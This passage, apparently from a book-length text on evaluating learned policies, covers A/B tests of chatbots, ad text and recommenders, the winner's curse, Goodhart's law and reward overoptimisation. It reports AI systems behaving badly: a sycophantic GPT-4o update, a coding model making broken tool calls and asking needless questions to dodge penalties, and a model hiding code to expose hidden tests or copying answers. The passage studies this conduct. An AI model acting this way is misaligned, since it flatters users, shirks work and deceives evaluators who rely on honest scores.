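A website or app can test a policy on new traffic far more cheaply than a laboratory can recruit callers. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to its current policy and others to a new one over the same weeks, then compares their average rewards. The users on the current policy serve as a concurrent control group, which NJFun lacked.

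The users in a live test are new only in a limited sense. Some of them probably contributed to the training log months earlier, because a large service has no separate group of new users to test on. But the policy is new to them, and they are the people the company means to serve.

### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply. About one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more of these hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up ratings.

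They first built a reward model called P[Love], which predicts whether a reply will get a heart. They trained it on a million conversations, chosen so that a tenth had hearts. On later conversations it scored 0.85 on a standard measure of discrimination, which means that, given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, it would score the first higher 85 per cent of the time.

Han and colleagues then checked P[Love] against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. They scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between a version's average score and the change in hearts in its past A/B test.

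Finally, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the weight given to P[Love] relative to two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, whose weights were fixed. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
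| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for the change | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted gain in hearts was fairly close to the gain with real users. P[Love] scores rose by 18 and 33 per cent, and both figures lie within the intervals for the live gains. This comparison is rough because the scores are much higher than the actual rate at which users gave hearts, so only the ratios between scores can serve as a forecast.

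It is less clear that users were better served. Han and colleagues give the falls in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because the model that produces the score was trained only on comparisons between pairs of replies, which leaves the score's zero point arbitrary. If the scores are on that model's raw scale, a gap of 0.25 puts the predicted chance that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's at about 56 per cent. The helpfulness score is also not strictly a goal measure, because all three versions were trained on it.

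People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Training picked up this pattern, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But farewells can explain only a small part of the gain. If adding "bye" doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, the rise in replies containing it from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase the rate of hearts by about 2 per cent, and the actual increase was 28 per cent. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It is harder to judge whether a more cheerful tone is an improvement than whether more farewells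 are.

Retention would be a natural goal measure, but Han and colleagues do not report it for the three versions. The test could hardly have detected the change in retention expected from their figures. The 28 per cent rise in hearts is only 0.028 percentage points. If the first-day ratio counts hearts per message, and if hearts caused people to return, the odds of returning would rise by about 0.02 per cent. The link may not be causal, since people who like the chatbot would both give hearts and come back.

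### Why a correlation of 0.95 may not last

Ten models are a small sample, but if they are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, regardless of the line's slope, so it could still have been 0.95 if every live change had been half the predicted size.

Training also changes which errors matter. Suppose that P[Love] overvalues farewells, and that all ten earlier models said "bye" in about 0.7 per cent of replies. The error would then raise all ten scores by the same amount and leave the correlation untouched. Once an algorithm starts searching for replies with high scores, it finds the overvalued farewells and produces more of them. The error now differs between the old model and the new one, so it distorts the predicted gain. The ten earlier models could not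 have revealed this, because none of them had been under pressure to find it. (The next section covers the theory of this effect, overoptimisation.)

Han and colleagues propose using P[Love] to block releases that would reduce the heart rate, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. The backtest supports this use reasonably well for models trained on other rewards, but less well for a model trained on P[Love] itself.

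### A million prompts but only a thousand hearts

Each version received a million prompts, but at one heart per thousand replies, the baseline earned only about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version earned 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. A few dozen enthusiastic users could produce the moderate version's gain of 97 hearts.

The published p-values, 0.034 for the moderate version and 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the aggressive one, were calculated as if every prompt were independent. But Meta randomly assigned users rather than prompts, and one person's prompts are likely to have similar outcomes, because some people give hearts freely and most never do. Ignoring this similarity makes the standard error too small, as with NJFun's repeated calls.

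The moderate version's p-value would rise above 0.05 if grouping by user increased the variance by just 17 per cent. With five prompts per user, that would take a correlation of only about 0.04 between one person's prompts. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large as reported. The evidence is therefore strong for the aggressive version's 28 per cent gain, but borderline for the 9.7 per cent gain of the moderate version, which Han and colleagues considered the better compromise.

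### Advertisements written to be clicked

Meta has also tested a policy trained on clicks. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations of an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser decides which to use. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of two advertisements had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. They trained it on about 7 million pairs of past advertisements that were identical except for the text.

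The reward model was right on only about 57 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This accuracy is better than it looks because the labels are noisy. An advertisement could enter the data with 2,000 views. At a click rate of 3 per cent, it would get about 60 clicks, and two equally good texts would typically differ by about 11 clicks through chance alone, which no model can predict.

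During training, the reward score kept rising while the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore monitored training with a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and had people compare some of the texts. They used both checks to decide which saved copy of the model to keep.

The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. About half got the new model, and the rest got a model trained to imitate curated advertisements. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent (p = 0.0296), from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of views. The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 13 per cent for this increase. Jiang and colleagues randomised by advertiser and analysed the results the same way, so they avoided the problem with Meta's heart test.

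Jiang and colleagues' main estimate adjusts for each advertiser's past click rate and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the click rates were 3.04 and 3.44 per cent, a gain of 13 per cent. They present this as support for the main result. It does support the direction, but it also shows how much the size of the gain depends on the analysis.

The gain may not come entirely from better wording. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5 per cent more variations, and Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so it might have found better ones even if the average text were no better. Some of the extra clicks may also have replaced clicks on the control group's advertisements, in which case the gain would shrink once everyone had the new model.

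Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But they used clicks, which they describe as a proxy for purchases, because purchases are rarer and the data on them is noisier. An ad text that attracts curious people who buy nothing would raise the click rate without helping the advertiser.

### Watching time and predicted preferences at Kuaishou

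A company with enough traffic can skip the reward model and train on what users did. The OneRec team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. The OneRec model generates recommendations for the next video.

The direct signal was viewing time, adjusted for video length. If someone watched 40 seconds of a one-minute video, the system ranked those 40 seconds against the same person's viewing times for other videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter counted as +1, videos the user marked "dislike" counted as −1, and the system ignored the rest. The reward model instead combined predictions for several kinds of response.

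The table shows results for the main Kuaishou app, relative to the previous version of OneRec. The middle and last columns come from separate A/B tests of what the team describes as the same set-up.

| Measure | Reward model | Direct signals | Direct signals, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.227% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.716% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +2.897% |
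| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +6.392% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +3.426% |

The OneRec team concludes that the reward model increases likes and comments more, while direct signals increase time in the app more. The differences in likes and comments are large enough to be convincing, but the gap in time in the app is only 0.03 percentage points, reported without confidence intervals. The two tests of direct signals differ by 0.07 points, more than twice that gap, so it could easily be noise. On the company's Lite app, the gap was 0.05 points and the two tests differed by 0.14. Combining both rewards gave intermediate gains in time in the app (+0.283 per cent) and comments (+8.8 per cent).

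The source of the training data made a clearer difference. When the team trained only on videos that Kuaishou's older system had recommended, time in the app rose by 0.165 per cent, but video views fell by 0.9 per cent and comments by 5.0 per cent. When the team added OneRec's own recommendations but kept the total amount of data about the same, all three rose. One reason may be that the team didn't know how likely the older system had been to pick each video, so it couldn't reweight the log and treated those videos as if OneRec had chosen them.

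In the final test, Kuaishou ran a larger model trained on direct signals on 5 per cent of its traffic for one week. Time in the app rose by 0.467 per cent on the main app and 0.741 per cent on Lite. A measure of retention over seven days rose by only 0.069 per cent on the main app and 0.034 per cent on Lite, so Lite gained more in time but less in retention.

A further test, on 1 per cent of traffic, turned off caching so that the new model handled every request. Views of "cold-start" videos, which have little viewing history, fell by 44.7 per cent on the main app and 36.7 per cent on Lite. An A/B test of viewers can't measure the likely effect on people who upload videos. They might give up if nobody sees their first attempts, but both groups of viewers would then have fewer new videos, so the comparison between them would barely change. New videos could also still find an audience in the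 other 99 per cent of traffic.

### A favourable test before the GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the tests run before the release.

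The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

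The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward. A policy that earns approval by agreeing with people will do well on all three measures, so a larger test would have had the same flaw. There is no sign that the result was a statistical fluke, and users in the test may well have preferred the new version, reply by reply.

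OpenAI tentatively attributes the sycophancy to several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

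Han and colleagues handled this better in Meta's heart experiment because they tracked helpfulness and read the replies themselves, so they could see what got worse as hearts increased. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results were good.

### Retraining every few hours

The policies described so far stayed fixed during their tests. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses a method it calls "real-time RL" to retrain its Composer model on users' responses, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delays by 10.3 per cent.

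Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first was to deliberately make broken tool calls (commands to edit files or run programs) when a task was hard. According to AI Beat (2026), the training pipeline had been discarding these malformed calls. Suppose that a successful edit earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and the model succeeds on 30 per cent of hard tasks. Trying then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because it never reaches the training data. The second was to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

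Frequent retraining lets each policy learn from the behaviour of a very recent one, which reduces the mismatch that Kuaishou had with its older log. But it also makes training and testing harder to separate, because the people who judge the version released at noon may also supply the reward for the one released in the evening. And no version is in use long enough for a one-week test, so a slow change in how people respond can't be traced to any of them.

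### Adding up the winners

Companies run many A/B tests and usually launch only the changes that show a significant gain. They often add up the measured gains from these launches to estimate what a team achieved in a year. Lee and Shen (2018) studied the bias in that total in *Winner's Curse*. The winner's curse applies in the same way when a company keeps every result above a threshold as when it picks one winner.

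Suppose the railway runs 100 tests on its app in a year. The true effects on ticket sales have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 per cent. The railway launches a change if its estimate exceeds 0.98 per cent, the usual threshold for significance. On average about eight changes qualify. Their estimates add up to 10.8 per cent, but their true effects add up to 5.4 per cent.

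Running more tests doesn't help, because the total bias grows with the number of launches. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) adds that a rule for choosing winners can look good on past tests because it fits chance patterns in them, then do poorly on future ones.

Lee and Shen's correction estimates how much each test should be expected to add to the excess:

expected excess = σ × φ((K − μ) / σ)

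Here μ is the true effect, σ is the standard error, K is the launch threshold and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The formula averages the error over all possible results, counting it as zero when the change isn't launched. The analyst adds up these averages for all 100 tests, including the failures, because any of the changes might have been launched by luck.

The true effects are unknown, so the analyst uses the estimates in their place. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first step of a calculation that could be repeated. In the railway example, this step lowers the estimated total by 6.1 points on average, from 10.8 to 4.7 per cent, which is much closer to the true 5.4. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which launches were overrated.

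Deng and colleagues also measured the bias in real tests. They randomly split the traffic in each of 1,026 experiments by one product team into two halves. In the first half, 168 experiments had a p-value below 0.1, compared with about 103 expected if none of the changes had any effect. These experiments generally showed smaller effects in the second half, which played no part in the selection. The shrinkage was greater in experiments with fewer users and slight for the largest effects, so a company has less reason to discount a large effect from a test with many users.

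*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter check by retesting four popular changes to web pages, such as rounded buttons, in eight new experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Even with this many users, the experiments could not measure revenue per user or purchase rates precisely enough, so they used measures such as clicks and items added to a basket. Companies may therefore train and test on proxies simply because the goal is too noisy to measure well.

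These were design changes, not learned policies, but selective publication could also inflate the reported gains of learned policies, as in the education trials. In the Facebook advertising test, an estimate had to be at least 6.0 per cent to be statistically significant, and the reported estimate was 6.7 per cent. Selective publication would tend to produce results just above the threshold, like this one, though it may not have happened here.

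### Holdouts and effects that fade

A *holdout* is a group of users who keep the old version while everyone else gets all the launched changes. Martini, a former LinkedIn manager, describes it as the usual remedy when a team's wins add up to a total that looks implausibly large. The company makes one comparison at the end of the period and reports it whatever the result, so the result needs no correction for selecting winners.

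If each of the railway app's 100 tests had split all users evenly, a holdout of 5 per cent would have a standard error about 2.3 times as large as a single test's, or 1.15 per cent. If the holdout showed the true total of 5.4 per cent, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 3.1 to 7.7 per cent, which is wide but excludes the 10.8 per cent that the team would have claimed. The two totals could also differ because some launches overlap, as when two changes persuade the same people to buy the same ticket.

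To maintain a holdout, engineers must keep the old version working, and the users in the group go without any real improvements. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* describes how Instagram set up a large holdout when it introduced advertising. As the advertising business grew, the company realised the holdout was costing far more than it was worth, and took months to shrink it safely.

A holdout that runs for months can also reveal effects that change with time. In a *novelty effect*, people respond to a change because it is new, and the response fades as they get used to it. Users of Meta's chatbot might enjoy the cheerful replies for a week and then find them tiresome. An effect can also grow over time if people need to learn how to use something. A one-week test, like Kuaishou's, gives a single average that doesn't show whether the effect will fade or grow.

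Analysts can look for a trend by plotting the difference between the groups against the number of weeks since each user first encountered the new policy. They should keep counting everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who have stopped using the service. Otherwise, a policy that drives away its unhappiest users would appear to improve.

A fading gain can also mean that the policy has become outdated. An advertising model trained on last year's clicks may miss this year's fashions. To check whether the policy is outdated or users have grown used to it, the company can keep some users on the old policy and switch a random part of that group to the new one several months later. Suppose the original gain was 2 per cent and has fallen to 0.5. If the gain among the newly switched users starts at 2 per cent, the policy still works on people who haven't met it, and the earlier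 users have probably grown used to it. If it starts at 0.5 per cent, the policy is probably outdated.

If a model changes every five hours, a holdout group kept on a fixed old version would measure the effect of the retraining process as a whole. After six months, the comparison could show whether retraining had left users better or worse off, but not which of the hundreds of versions was responsible.

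## When the score rises and the goal does not

Suppose the railway can't check whether callers got the right timetable. Its log counts a call as completed when the caller hears a timetable and hangs up without asking for an operator. A learning algorithm stops mentioning operators in the prompts, fewer callers ask for one, and completion rises from 70 to 80 per cent. The railway then runs a trial with 10,000 new callers, randomly assigned to the old or the new prompts, and finds the same ten-point gain. The callers given the new prompts aren't told about operators either, and more of them hang up with a timetable for the wrong station.

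A trial with new users reveals errors that depend on which callers supplied the training data, such as successes that happened by chance, but it can't reveal a flaw in the scoring rule, because the same rule applies to every caller. Detecting such a flaw requires a separate measure of the goal, such as NJFun's caller ratings, which did not rise with the completion rate.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

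The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The railway relies on such a regularity, since callers who don't ask for an operator have usually got what they needed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four forms, which often occur together:

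| Form | How the relationship breaks | Example on the railway line |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the score also selects for irrelevant things that affect it | One recorded voice makes people less inclined to ask for an operator, whether or not the timetable is right |
| Extremal | Optimisation leads to situations in which the old relationship no longer holds | Logged calls last up to three minutes, but the new policy produces ten-minute calls that people abandon out of exhaustion after hearing a timetable |
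| Causal | The designers' intervention changes the score without changing what made it informative | People who give a full date usually complete their calls because they have planned a trip, so the designers reward getting a date, but asking everyone for one doesn't give them a plan |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals manipulates the score | A contractor who earns a fee per completed call has staff ring the line, listen to any timetable and hang up |

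The regressional form is easy to confuse with the winner's curse, because the shrinkage formula given earlier describes both. Let Z be everything other than the goal that affects a policy's score. Suppose the goal and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points across policies. On average, a policy that scores 10 points above the mean is only 5 points above the mean on the goal.

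In the winner's curse, Z is sampling error in the log, so the policy's score would probably drop when thousands of new people called. In the regressional form, Z is a lasting property of the policy, such as the recorded voice, so the policy would keep the full 10 points with new callers, and only a measure of the goal would show that half of those points were worthless. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse as "Goodhart's curse", but a designer needs different data to detect each.

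*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. That form is certainly the mildest, because under the assumptions above a higher score still means a higher expected goal. The designers gain less than they hoped but don't lose anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the log contains no examples of the situations in which the proxy fails.

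### A peak in the true reward

Researchers use the term *overoptimisation* when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the goal measure stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this develops in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two replies the gold model scored higher, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

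They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy's replies have the same probabilities as before and grows as the probabilities change. With d as the square root of this divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

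Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a value of β times that distance.

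Gao and colleagues show the fitted coefficients only in graphs, so this example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold reward for best-of-n then peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this distance corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies.

| Replies to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
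| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The average proxy score rises with each row of the table because having more replies to choose from can only raise the best one's score. The proxy score does not show where the gold reward begins to fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. More training data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

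The averages hide how scores change on individual prompts, such as the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten replies, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a reply about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold score is evidently an imperfect measure of how well a reply answers a riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, so the curves cover only part of the problem.

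### More capable agents and sudden failures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the agent becomes more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, which covered traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an arcade game. They also defined the true reward for each, so they could calculate both. In their main experiment, they made the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger.

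In one traffic case, the reward was average speed and the goal was short commutes. An automated car had to merge onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks let it merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute became longer because the stopped car's passengers were stuck on the ramp.

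As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated.

The count of five depends partly on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but made treatment more expensive. This counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment, and a patient with generous insurance might consider it a success. The other four proxies did no harm as networks grew. In the arcade game, agents trained to survive while shooting as little as possible also scored more points as they became more capable. But a different game proxy that seemed harmless in the comparison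 of network sizes lowered the true reward when training lasted longer, so testing one kind of capability is not enough.

### Later evidence on the curve

The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between replies. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure the goal, and the reinforcement-learning formula again fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Long replies often raise scores without improving quality, but adding a penalty for them did not prevent the decline.

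Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as:

√ min(log M, K)

The reasoning is similar to that behind the winner's curse table, where the highest of many draws rises slowly with the number of draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so we can't use them to identify anything much better than the best of those replies. The divergence limit separately restricts how selective the policy can be. Once K exceeds about log M, the policy moves further from its starting point without more information about which replies are good. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8.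 If we ignore constants, a hundred times as much data supports only 50 per cent more divergence and yields about 22 per cent more gain.

The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The gold standard was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

Rising and then falling is only one possible pattern for the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists others, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward gets every value wrong, but optimising it does no harm because it still ranks every option correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors into categories, some of which help training.

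*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in which no rise is visible at all. Its legal reasoning model earned more proxy reward as training continued, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy may have peaked before step 15, and 84 questions give noisy estimates. But on a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the starting model had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the starting model's mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

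### When a correlated proxy is safe

Whether excessive optimisation of a proxy is useless for the goal or harmful to it depends heavily on how often the proxy makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and call the useless case the "weak" Goodhart's law and the harmful case the "strong" law.

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score, far more than any ordinary difference between replies. There is a 1 per cent chance that a set of ten replies includes a buggy one, so choosing the highest score nearly always means choosing a good reply. With 5,000 replies, the chance rises to over 99 per cent, and the chosen reply is almost certainly buggy. If the bug is unrelated to quality, that reply is no better than average, so selection no longer helps. Selection does harm if buggy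 replies are worse than average.

A high correlation in the log doesn't rule this out, because rare errors hardly affect it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. The same thing could happen on the railway line, here with invented numbers:

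| What the system does | Share of logged calls | Calls scored as completed | Callers who got what they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the station | 49% | 80% | 90% |
| Moves on | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads out any timetable and hangs up | 2% | 100% | 10% |

The score is a useful proxy only while the algorithm stays close to the logging policy. Weighted by the shares in the log, the correlation between the last two columns is about 0.75. But an algorithm free to maximise the score would hang up on everyone, and the share of callers who got what they needed would fall from 69 to 10 per cent. If the designers instead let the algorithm at most double the share of any action, it would confirm the station in 96 per cent of calls and hang up in 4 per cent, and 87 per cent of callers would get what they needed.

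### Automatic tests of coding agents

The closest modern equivalent of NJFun's completion score is the automatic test of a coding agent, a language model that edits software. The agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. A program then runs tests and records a pass or fail. The project's maintainers, who decide which patches to merge, also care whether the patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

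In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared passing tests with being ready to merge on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged none of them ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so up to about half of all passing patches could still be ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to write theirs.

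METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in March. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passed the tests on 60 per cent of tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 27 per cent, its adjusted merge rate would be about 40 per cent.

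The models' adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the human patches' 68 per cent merge rate, which could easily be 7 points off because it is based on only 47 patches. Some maintainers may also have recognised the old human patches, which would raise that rate and make the adjusted gap look too large. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

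As with the image classifiers, a gap between test scores and merge rates need not change the differences between models. It matters more whether the gap widens as scores rise, but the evidence for that is weak. Merge rates appeared to improve by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

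### When the test itself is wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these tasks to be broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the full set is broken, but the true share may be higher because only the flagged tasks received a closer review.

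Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so they lower scores by rejecting valid work. Others raise scores by checking too little and letting incomplete work pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review.

The pass rate is suspiciously high. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. The same review counted only about 30 tasks whose tests check too little. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some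 models copied answers from the projects' commit histories.

Agents can also attack the scoring directly. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

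| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The first is the most relevant to someone who wants finished work, because an answer obtained by cheating is useless to them. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. Testing it on new tasks of the same kind wouldn't settle how able it is, because a model that looks for hidden tests will probably look for them there too.

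This is close to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which the policy manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to measure the goal separately and keep that measure out of training. On the legal questions, the accuracy check revealed a failure even though the proxy reward was improving. A single overall measure may still miss a specific fault. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robot policies completed more tasks as training went on but also made one kind of mistake more often. Reading individual outputs helps catch such faults, as it did with the "bye" replies of Meta's chatbot. OpenAI, by contrast, had no test that measured sycophancy before it released GPT-4o.

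Measuring the goal also takes a lot of data. The railway would need about 1,370 survey answers for each policy to detect a fall from 70 to 65 per cent in the share of callers who got what they needed, according to the power formula used for NJFun. A survey used to choose among hundreds of policies becomes another score to optimise, as a held-out log does when it is used for tuning.

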